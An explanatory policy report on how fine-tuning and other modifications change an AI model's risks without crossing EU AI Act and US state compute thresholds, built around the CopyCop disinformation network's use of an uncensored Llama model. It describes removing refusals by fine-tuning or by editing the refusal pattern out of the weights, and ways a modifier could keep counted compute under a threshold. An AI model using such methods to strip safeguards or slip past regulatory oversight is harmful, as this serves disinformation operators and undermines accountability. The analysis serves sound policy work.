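# Fine-tuning that changes an AI model's risks without crossing compute thresholds

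## Fine-tuning, training compute and systemic risk

Fine-tuning is the further training of a trained AI model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Companies, researchers and hobbyists use it to fit a general model to a particular job, such as answering tax questions or sorting medical records. It can also remove a model's safeguards, make it better at persuading people, or give it abilities that its developer never tested. AI laws in the European Union and several US states single out models for the closest scrutiny largely by how much computation went into training them, and fine-tuning needs very little.

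A Russian influence operation that researchers call Storm-1516 or CopyCop shows how people can modify and use a model without its developer's involvement. Recorded Future's Insikt Group, in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), counted more than 300 new websites in under nine months, most of them posing as news outlets, and judged that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs them. It also judged that the network probably writes its articles with one of two "uncensored" versions of Llama 3 8B, a small language model that Meta lets anyone download. Other people had altered and published these versions, and Meta had no part in the alterations or the operation. Russian military intelligence helped pay for the operation's server, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*,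 issued on 31 December 2024. At a Moscow round table a few weeks later, Dougan boasted that a server in his home produced almost 90,000 articles a month, according to gnidaproject's *New John Mark Dougan's fake media network*. He also complained there of the Western bias of Western models, and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles on which to fine-tune them.

It is unclear whether Dougan ever carried out the retraining on TASS articles, since Insikt Group documents the request but not the result. There is better evidence about which model he used. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, had seven language models rewrite the network's French articles, on the principle that a model changes machine-written text less than human text. They found that the Llama 3 family was a likely source, with some sign that models from the French company Mistral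 were used too. Hackers published files from Dougan's computers in November 2026, which may reveal more. Bernhard (2026), in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“*, writes that the files include a simulation of Dougan's program for spreading such articles in bulk.

### Weights, pre-training and fine-tuning

A language model is a very large formula. The numbers in it, called weights, determine how likely each possible output is for a given input text. Llama 3 8B has about eight billion of them. Developers arrive at the weights by training. In the first stage, pre-training, software feeds the model passages from a huge collection of text and compares its prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the token that actually follows. The software then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats the process over trillions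 of tokens. The resulting model can continue a legal brief, a recipe or a computer program, because the collection contained all of these, but it has no settled way of responding to a user and may well follow a question with more questions.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies requests paired with good answers and trains the model to predict those answers token by token, much as in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring method rates them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The scores might come from people choosing the better of two replies or from a program that checks whether code runs. In distillation, the trainer collects another model's answers, or the probabilities it assigns to each token, and trains the model to reproduce them. The other model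 is usually stronger than the one being trained, and distillation can transfer skills from one developer's model to another's.

Original providers use these methods before release to turn the pre-trained model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines harmful requests. A downstream modifier who has the weights therefore has the same tools the provider used to add the safeguards, and can use them after the provider has finished.

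Pre-training still takes most of the computation used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites an estimate that later stages took about 20 percent of the training computation for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The study describes even that share as a possible sign of a shift toward those stages.

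### From the original provider to the user

Other developers often modify a model between its original training and its use. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) calls anyone who modifies another actor's model a "downstream developer", whether they use fine-tuning, scaffolding (software around the model that lets it use tools or work in steps) or other techniques. Downstream developers range from individuals to large corporations, and their number is likely to grow. Most of their work is useful, and the original provider could not do it for them because it lacks the staff and the knowledge of each trade. Icard and colleagues, for example, sorted the articles in their study by fine-tuning a Llama model of the same size as Dougan's to extract structured facts from news stories.

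The chain can include several parties. In the CopyCop case, it probably ran from Meta to whoever made the uncensored version, then through Hugging Face, a public hub for sharing models, to the operators in Russia, and finally to readers who thought they had found a local paper. Nobody in such a chain sees all of it. Williams and colleagues point out that the original provider is unlikely to foresee every modification, while the modifier may know too little about the model to recognise what a change has done to it.

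A provider's control over fine-tuning depends on who holds the weights. Llama 3 is an open-weight model, meaning that Meta publishes its weights and anyone can copy them, train the model further on their own hardware and share the result. Meta's licence sets conditions, but Meta cannot recall a copy or see what happens to it. A company that keeps its weights private can still sell fine-tuning through its own interface. The customer uploads training examples, the company runs the training on its own machines, and the customer gets access to the altered model but not its weights. The company can screen the examples, test the altered model before making it available, and close the customer's account if something goes wrong. It may do these things badly, and harmful training data can look innocent.

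### Why legislators count operations

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is the total number of them in a training run. (The similar-looking FLOPS, operations per second, measures the speed of a chip.) A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

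where two of the six operations go on running a token through the model and four on working backwards to find how each weight should change. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on some 15 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or about 7 × 10²³ FLOP.

The European Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Some models above that threshold may not qualify, and some below it may. The EU's AI Act itself presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has capabilities matching those of the most advanced models. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Llama 3 8B's training compute is well above the lower threshold but only about one-fourteenth of the higher one.

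Fine-tuning the model on 10,000 news articles of a thousand tokens each, in a single pass, takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the same rule. That is less than a millionth of the compute Meta used to train it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier counts as a provider only when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Legislators had good reasons to choose compute, and Erben and colleagues give four. The first is that compute tracks capability. In a comparison of 231 language models by the research group Epoch AI, which they cite, models trained with more compute predicted text better. Compute is also known early, because developers have to plan for the chips before training begins, when there is no finished model to test. Outsiders can check it, since a cloud company knows roughly how much computing a customer has used without reading the customer's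 code or data. And it costs money, so a high threshold applies to the firms with the most resources and spares small developers. Erben and colleagues add that compute is hard to cheat on, because using less of it generally produces a weaker model. They concede that it is an imperfect measure of capability, because better algorithms keep getting more out of each operation.

The Commission can designate a model below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model should not be classified as having systemic risk.

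### What the law means by systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk more narrowly than everyday usage does. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the providers, modifiers and users among whom fine-tuned copies are distributed.

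A harm can be serious and widespread without meeting this definition. A network of fake newspapers running on an eight-billion-parameter model probably does not meet it, because many models far less capable than the leading ones can do the same work. The definition is more likely to apply when a modifier takes one of the strongest models and improves a capability that only such models have, or weakens the restrictions on it.

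The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document through which providers can show that they comply, names four systemic risks for signatories to assess in every case:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Harmful manipulation is the closest of these to disinformation. The Code describes it as using persuasion, deception or personal targeting to strategically distort what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do. Long conversations in which the user does not notice the influence are a particular concern. Cheap articles produced in bulk only marginally fit that description, while a chatbot trained to change voters' minds one at a time would fit it much better.

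### Capability, inclination and refusal

Fine-tuning can change what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what it refuses to do. A test for one of these may miss a change in another.

A capability is something a model can do when a person makes a serious effort to draw it out, such as finding a flaw in software. Erben and colleagues write that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can substantially improve particular capabilities with modest compute. They add that total compute gives some indication of a model's overall performance across many tasks but doesn't reliably predict its performance on any single task. Both points matter for safety because the worry is usually about a few specific skills. Fine-tuning can also increase risk when no one intends harm. For example, a firm that trains a model to find bugs in its own products also makes it better at finding bugs in other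 companies' products.

Inclination is what a model does when a request leaves it some room. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) reports an experiment in which Llama 3.1 had to write propaganda articles on 250 set theses. An automatic classifier labelled 77 percent of the original model's articles as propaganda. After fine-tuning, the share fell to between 10 and 28 percent, depending on the method. The fine-tuned models still produced articles, but with far fewer devices such as loaded language and flag-waving. Supervised fine-tuning reduced these from 24 per article to about 6. Fine-tuning could also make a model more inclined to write propaganda. A model's inclination is also hard to guess from its origins. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared four variants of Google's Gemma 3 12B on Russian disinformation. Their leanings depended more on the make-up of the training texts, the coverage of each language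 and the format of the exchange than on the culture the fine-tuning nominally came from. The study covered only one base model, so this finding may not hold for others.

Refusal is a trained behavior. A model that refuses to explain how to acquire chemical weapons, an example from Williams and colleagues, may still contain much of the relevant knowledge, so someone who overrides the refusal does not need to teach it anything. The model could score the same on capability tests before and after the change.

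The CopyCop articles show all three. Llama 3 8B could already write a passable news story, and the uncensored versions had lost the refusals. The slant came at least partly from the prompt, which changes no weights. In 2,646 French articles from 84 of the network's sites, Icard and colleagues found leftover instructions and other traces of the model's workings on 50 sites. One article still contained a ten-point checklist on which the model had marked its instructions as completed, including to condemn President Macron and President Zelensky, speak well of Putin, and mention no other media. Training on TASS articles could have moved that slant into the weights, where it would appear without instructions and leave no such checklist for researchers to find. Recorded Future's Insikt Group suspects that uncensoring also made the model worse at following directions, since some of the sites published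 its requests for clarification instead of news.

Training compute is a useful measure of risk as long as models trained with little compute are weak, which is broadly true when a developer starts from scratch. Someone who modifies an existing model starts from weights that another developer has already trained with 10²³ operations, or a thousand times that, and can change what the model will do with a tiny fraction of that compute. The risk may therefore change with almost no additional training, and a compute threshold can miss the change.

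## How the thresholds count further training

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties. Recital 97 states only that people may modify or fine-tune such models into new ones. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out when a modifier takes on those duties. They are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

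### The Commission's test

On the Commission's interpretation, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission draws on the Blue Guide, the EU's handbook on product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. This idea is hard to apply to a language model because a modifier would have to run the same tests for dangerous capabilities before and after fine-tuning to find out whether the systemic risk had changed, and few modifiers are equipped to do that.

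The Commission therefore gives them a figure they can calculate. A modifier counts as a provider if

training compute of the modification ÷ training compute of the original model > 1/3

Some providers keep the original model's training compute secret. If the modifier cannot be expected to know this figure and cannot estimate it, a fixed limit applies instead. For an original model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²².

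The Commission calls the one-third rule "indicative", so it is unclear what happens when the rule and the underlying test give different results. Suppose someone strips the safeguards from one of the most capable models with a few hours of fine-tuning. This uses a tiny share of the original training compute but could well change the systemic risk significantly. A regulator could argue that this person is now a provider, citing the underlying test and the Commission's statement that a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary.

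The European Commission has given companies a different impression by writing, in its published answers to common questions, that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it identifies with the one-third rule. It presents the high threshold as an assurance that most fine-tuning will bring no provider duties. The guidelines also spell out exceptions in both directions to the 10²³ threshold for classifying a model as general-purpose, but they spell out none for modifiers. In practice, the one-third rule will probably decide nearly every case.

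The Commission chose this level because it expected that so much extra training would change a model enough for authorities and downstream companies to need to know about it. Such training would also probably involve a lot of new data, which matters for copyright. For models with systemic risk, the Commission also says that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effect of such a large modification. It acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as primarily forward-looking.

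A modifier's duties after crossing the threshold depend on the original model. If it is an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier has to document only the changes and the new training data. If it has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the duties that come with such a model.

### A third of pre-training, measured in tokens

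The Commission also estimates training compute with the six-operations rule, so a model with P weights that its provider trained on D tokens took about 6 × P × D operations. Fine-tuning all of its weights on T tokens, with E passes through the data, takes about 6 × P × T × E. Dividing the second figure by the first gives

compute share ≈ (6 × P × T × E) ÷ (6 × P × D) = (T × E) ÷ D

The number of weights cancels out, so a modifier crosses the threshold only by running more than a third as many tokens through the model as the original provider did. The Commission intended this because training on the same dataset takes more compute when the model is larger. A fixed limit would therefore cover a modification of a large model but not an identical modification of a small one.

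For example, a provider that trains a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens uses 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold for presumed systemic risk. If a modifier then fine-tunes the model with three passes through 10 million tokens, roughly the length of eighty novels, this takes 6 × 70 billion × 30 million, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is two millionths of the original training compute.

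The threshold for this model is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 170,000 times the compute the modifier used. To reach it, the modifier would have to train on the same eighty novels 500,000 times or on 5 trillion tokens of fresh data. That is more than the 3.3 trillion tokens used to train one of the Commission's small reference examples from scratch.

The Commission's annex assumes that an H100, a widely used AI chip, peaks at 989 trillion operations per second and that training achieves half that rate. On those assumptions, the fine-tuning run would take one chip seven hours, although in practice the work would have to be spread over several chips because the model is too large for one chip's memory. Reaching the one-third threshold would take 1,000 chips about seven weeks.

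Fine-tuning methods that use less compute make the share smaller still. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The software still has to run each token forwards and backwards through the whole model, but it can skip calculating how each original weight should change, which removes about two of the six operations. To reach the threshold, a modifier using LoRA would need half as many tokens as pre-training, instead of a third.

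### What goes into the count

The six-operations rule covers only the training itself, but developers also use compute to prepare data, run tests and do research. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. For a model with systemic risk, and when deciding whether a model has it, the Commission uses a broader "cumulative" figure, which generally includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

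The difference can be large when a model generates its own training data. The Commission gives the example of a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The cumulative figure includes the compute used to generate all 100, provided the data is not public. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six. If the samples are all the same length and come from the model being trained, generating 100 takes more than three times as much compute as training on 10. The same modification could therefore fall below the one-third threshold on the narrow count and above it on the broad one. This matters mostly for large-scale reinforcement learning, where models generate many answers.

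Both figures exclude other kinds of compute. A modifier who distils skills from a stronger model does not have to count the compute used to train that model, even if it was a hundred times more than was used to train the student model. The cumulative figure also excludes compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data or to do exploratory research, such as failed experiments that taught the developers a more efficient method. A group could use 10²² FLOP searching for the best way to add a dangerous skill, and then report only the 10¹⁹ FLOP of the final run.

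Most of these exclusions are sensible for estimating how much training a model has had. Nobody could trace the compute behind every public document on the internet, and counting safety tests would penalize companies for running them. But with these exclusions, the compute share measures only the compute used in the last step, and much of a modification's effect may come from knowledge or data that someone else produced.

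### Unknown originals, chains of modifiers and merged models

The fixed thresholds that apply when the original model's training compute is unknown usually make the rule stricter. If the modifier in the example did not know how much compute was used to train the 70-billion-parameter model, and could not estimate it, the threshold would fall from 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, a factor of 63. For a systemic-risk model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would fall by a factor of 50. The modifier's duties would then depend on how much the original developer had disclosed about training compute.

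Not knowing the original model's training compute can also raise the threshold for a modifier, if the Commission has designated the model as having systemic risk despite its lower training compute. For such a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP if the modifier knows the figure and 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if not.

This probably won't come up often. Anyone can look up the number of weights in an open-weight model, and developers often publish the number of training tokens, so a modifier can usually estimate the compute. The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30 percent. Even the lowest limit is far above the compute used in ordinary fine-tuning. On the 70-billion-parameter model, that limit of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP corresponds to about 79 billion tokens, over 2,600 times what the modifier in the example used.

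When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's own interface, it may be unclear which of them is the modifier. The Commission leaves this to case-by-case assessment and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. If the provider is the modifier, the one-third rule does not apply. The altered version is then a later stage of the provider's own model, and the provider's existing duties cover it.

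Several modifiers in a row can each stay below the threshold while their combined compute goes well beyond it. Suppose three companies train a model in turn, each using just under a third of all the compute already spent on it. The total grows by a factor of almost 4/3 each time and reaches about 2.4 times the original amount, without any of the three becoming a provider. If each company instead compares its run with the first model's training, the total can almost double. The guidelines do not specify which comparison is right. They also have no rule for a single modifier who splits one long run into several releases. However, the Commission treats everything an original provider does to a model as one lifecycle, and the same reasoning would suggest adding the stages together.

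But closing this gap would do little about small modifications. If a thousand people in turn repeated the fine-tuning run from the example, their combined compute share would be 0.2 percent. The CopyCop network probably used a model that one party had uncensored and another deployed, and adding up their compute would not have brought either near the threshold.

A modifier can merge two models with the same architecture by averaging their weights. For two 70-billion-parameter models, this takes about 140 billion operations, or around 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the compute used to train one of them. The Commission accounts for merging in its cumulative figure, which must include the compute used to train all the weights that go into a merged model. If each of the two models took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the merged model has a cumulative figure of 1.26 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold for presumed systemic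 risk even though both original models were below it.

The person who merged them is much less clearly a provider. The narrow count applies to models without systemic risk, and averaging adds almost nothing to it. Depending on which count applies, a hobbyist who merges two popular models has either made one with presumed systemic risk or done nothing that counts under the one-third rule. The result is especially odd when both models are fine-tuned versions of the same original, because they share nearly all of their training and the guidelines do not specify whether to count the shared part once or twice.

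A modifier can also edit the weights directly. One way to uncensor a model is to find the pattern in its internal activity that accompanies refusals and remove that pattern from the weights. Finding the pattern by running 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens each through the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or two billionths of the original training compute. Since no training takes place, the compute share may well count as zero.

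### From the April 2025 draft to the rule in force

The Commission first proposed fixed limits. In the draft it opened for consultation on 22 April 2025, a model counted as general-purpose above 10²² FLOP, and anyone who modified one became a provider if the modification used more than a third of that amount, about 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Someone who modified a model with systemic risk became the provider of a new systemic-risk model if the modification used more than a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. Someone who modified a model without systemic risk became such a provider if the original training and the modification together exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP.

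The final text replaced these limits with the relative rule and kept fixed figures only for cases where the original compute is unknown. This raised the threshold for the 70-billion-parameter model more than 600-fold. A company that continued the model's pre-training on 8 billion tokens of medical or legal text would have become a provider under the draft, but does not under the final text. The fine-tuning run in the example would have fallen below the draft's limit too, since it used about 1/260 of that much compute.

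The change matters most for the strongest models. For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the draft set the threshold at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the final rule sets it at 1.7 × 10²⁶. A modifier can now further train a model that already has systemic risk, using sixteen times the compute that creates a presumption of systemic risk in a new model, and remain below the threshold. The Commission's argument about equal treatment explains why a relative rule is fair to modifiers of small models. It is less convincing about risk, because the same dataset could make a highly capable model much more dangerous than it would make a weak one.

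The final text also has no direct equivalent to the draft's combined total, which added the modifier's compute to the original provider's. If a provider trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a modifier adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total is above 10²⁵, but the modifier has added only 22 percent of the original compute. The draft would have made the modifier the provider of a systemic-risk model. Under the final rule, the modifier becomes a provider only if the Commission finds a significant change despite the low compute share.

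The Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives the guidelines' publication date as 18 July 2025, but some accounts give later dates. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, gives both 28 April 2026 and 18 July 2026, though it describes the same 10²³ threshold. The confusion may come from the formal adoption process, since the artificialintelligenceact.eu *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) described the July 2025 text as a draft that the Commission would formally adopt once it had translations into all EU languages. There is no good evidence of a revised text.

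The 10²⁵ threshold has been under more pressure. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and the LexisNexis summary *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among that year's priorities. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, even though tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

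The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, attributes the amendments to problems such as missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Mayer Brown's list of the changes includes new deadlines and a ban on "nudifier" apps but doesn't mention the compute threshold, so the threshold seems unchanged. Raising it would not change the one-third rule, but it would raise the fixed limit for systemic-risk models whose original compute is unknown.

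### A modification above one third

At least one well-known product appears to have exceeded the threshold. In March 2026 the American company Cursor released Composer 2, a model for writing and editing software. Users soon noticed a model identifier showing that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Lee Robinson of Cursor then wrote that about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base, and that the rest was Cursor's own training. This implies that Cursor used about three times as much compute as the base model had, or nine times the threshold.

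Composer 2 may have crossed the systemic-risk threshold as well. Kimi K2.5 uses about 32 billion of its weights for each token, and Moonshot trained it on some 30 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If that is a quarter of Composer 2's total, the total is around 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Both figures are rough, and Robinson did not explain what he had counted. He may have included answers that the model generated during reinforcement learning. The Commission leaves these out of the narrow count, at least where they do not directly contribute to updating the weights.

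The most relevant systemic risk for a coding model is cyber offence. Cursor offers Composer 2 only through its own products and keeps control of the weights, so it can monitor use and withdraw the model. In those respects, Composer 2 is safer than an uncensored copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and which may have taken a few hours to make. Yet the one-third rule applies to Composer 2 and not to the uncensored copy. The rule is a defensible way to find companies that have in effect developed a new model, but a poor way to rank modifications by danger.

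### How American states count fine-tuning

California's legislature addressed the question a year before the Commission did, in the bill SB 1047. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. For a model just above the main threshold, that is 30 percent of the original compute, close to the share the Commission later chose. Because the limit was fixed, this share would have fallen as original models were trained with more compute.

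SB 1047 also classed copies with less fine-tuning than the threshold as "derivatives" of the original model. It required the original developer to take reasonable care that neither the original nor its derivatives would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Makers of open-weight models objected that they could not control what others did with their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

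A year later he signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as following a stricter predecessor. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law covers a model if it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

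On the more natural reading of California's law, someone who modifies a very large model becomes a "frontier developer" only if they supply more than 10²⁶ operations themselves. The law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person has used, or intends to use, to train the model. The sentence about later fine-tuning would then be there to stop a developer from splitting its own training into stages. If the original developer's operations also counted toward the modifier's total, the law would apply to somebody who fine-tuned a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations on a single page of text.

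Illinois uses almost the same wording. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the signed act counts later fine-tuning towards 10²⁶ operations. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The heaviest duties, to publish a safety framework and hire outside auditors, begin in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They apply only to developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million, so most modifiers would be exempt even if they passed the compute threshold.

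Illinois legislators considered stating explicitly who counts as the developer of a modified frontier model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed in May, had a clause covering modified versions created by an unaffiliated person. The original developer would not have counted as the frontier developer of such a version. The modifier would have, but only by meeting the definition "with respect to that modified or derivative version". The bill the Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, omits the clause. That bill defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", which again suggests that the modifier's own compute is what counts, though less clearly than in California.

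The Senate's text also has a trigger that does not depend on compute. A frontier developer must publish a new transparency report before or when it releases a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model, and large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. A small amount of fine-tuning could meet that description. However, the reporting requirement applies only to companies that are already frontier developers, not to an outsider who makes the same change to a downloaded copy.

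The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models that a developer had made by distilling one of those, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The Commission's count largely leaves out distillation. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's law, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the laws of the three states as substantially harmonised.

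The table shows how much training a modifier must do to count as a provider or developer under each rule. The last column compares that amount with the 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in the worked example. For the American laws in force or due to take effect, it assumes that only the modifier's own compute counts.

| Rule | Compute the modifier must use | Multiple of the example |
|---|---|---|
| EU, original compute known | More than a third of the original (2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the example) | 170,000 |
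| EU, original compute unknown, no systemic risk | More than 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | 2,600 |
| EU, original compute unknown, systemic risk | More than 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 260,000 |
| EU draft of April 2025, ordinary model | More than 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP | 260 |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | At least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and over $10 million, on a covered model | 2.4 million |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act as amended, Illinois act | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.9 million |

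The American thresholds also leave out most of the models that people fine-tune. The 70-billion-parameter model took about a sixteenth of 10²⁶ operations to train. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models are above the threshold today, and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The state laws will therefore apply to more original developers. On the more natural reading, though, they will still cover a modifier only if it uses more than 10²⁶ operations of its own, however capable the original model is.

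## Why a little further training can change a model so much

Pre-training gives a language model nearly all of its knowledge and skills, and fine-tuning mostly changes which of them the model uses. For example, the pre-training data for a large model contains many worked mathematics problems, some careful and some careless, and the model can continue a text in either style. Because the model already knows algebra, fine-tuning it to produce careful solutions only has to make the careful style more likely, which takes far less training than teaching it algebra did.

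### What one training update does

In supervised fine-tuning, the software turns the probability that the model gives to the correct next token into a score called the loss:

loss = −log(probability of the correct token)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 10 percent gives a loss of 2.3, and a probability of 50 percent gives 0.7. The software then calculates the gradient, which is how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight grew slightly. Finally, it moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

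new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that the trainer chooses. Many trainers use Adam, a method that rescales the gradients so that each update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate.

Fine-tuning can change a model a lot while moving each weight only slightly. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights in 315 updates. The learning rate never exceeded 0.00001 and fell to zero by the end, so even a weight that every update pushed the same way would have moved by only about 0.0016. But the model's output depends on all 32 billion weights together, and the gradient gives the helpful direction for each one. Billions of small changes that all favour the same token can raise its probability a lot.

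A small change also grows as the model writes. The model chooses each token based partly on the ones it has already written, so a different opening can redirect a whole answer. Muennighoff and colleagues showed this without changing the weights. When their fine-tuned model was about to stop reasoning, they blocked the token that ends the reasoning and inserted the word "Wait". The model often rechecked its work and corrected a mistake. Doing this several times per question raised its score on a mathematics contest from 50 to 57 percent. The model already had the ability to correct those answers.

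### How LoRA works

A model keeps most of its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. Full fine-tuning changes every number in them. LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed at Microsoft, leaves each original matrix W fixed and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

W′ = W + BA

One of the matrices in GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million numbers. If the trainer chooses a rank of 4, B has 12,288 rows and 4 columns, and A has 4 rows and 12,288 columns. Together they hold 98,304 numbers, one for every 1,536 in the original matrix, W. Training changes only these numbers. B starts out as all zeros, so BA is also zero, and the model behaves as it did before until the first update.

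The product BA has the same dimensions as W and can change every number in it, but only in a restricted way. With a rank of 4, A measures four patterns in the layer's input, and B adds four corresponding patterns to its output. That can be enough to make an existing language model respond differently to a certain kind of request, though it would be far too little to build one. Hu and colleagues guessed that the changes made in fine-tuning are simple in this sense, and found that a rank of one or two was enough for GPT-3 on the tasks they tested.

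LoRA mainly reduces the hardware needed. Hu and colleagues trained only two kinds of matrix in GPT-3, which cut the numbers to be trained from 175 billion to about 18 million. The memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file that stores the result shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The number of operations falls by only about a third. A modifier can publish the small file on its own, and anyone who has the original weights can add BA to W to get a model that runs as fast as the original.

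*LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 study by the American AI company Thinking Machines, explains why training so few weights can be enough. Earlier research found that a neural network can store about two bits of information per weight. Each token of ordinary text contains about one bit of information that a trained model could not have predicted. The 1,000 examples in the s1 experiment total 4.7 million tokens, so on these figures about 2.4 million trained weights could store them word for word. Learning the examples' general lesson should take fewer, though Thinking Machines calls the exact requirement an open question.

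Reinforcement learning needs even less capacity. In the common form that Thinking Machines tested, each whole answer gets a single score, which conveys about one bit. One experiment used roughly 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, or about 320,000 bits in total. The smallest possible LoRA, which has a rank of one, has 3 million trained numbers for the eight-billion-weight model in that experiment, far more than are needed to store that much information. As expected, LoRA of this rank learned as well as full fine-tuning.

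### Removing an ability and adding one

Training compute is a poor guide to a modification's effect unless one also knows what the modifier was trying to do. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) write that adding skills or knowledge to a model is "much harder" than removing them. They offer no experiment or citation for this, but there are good reasons to believe it.

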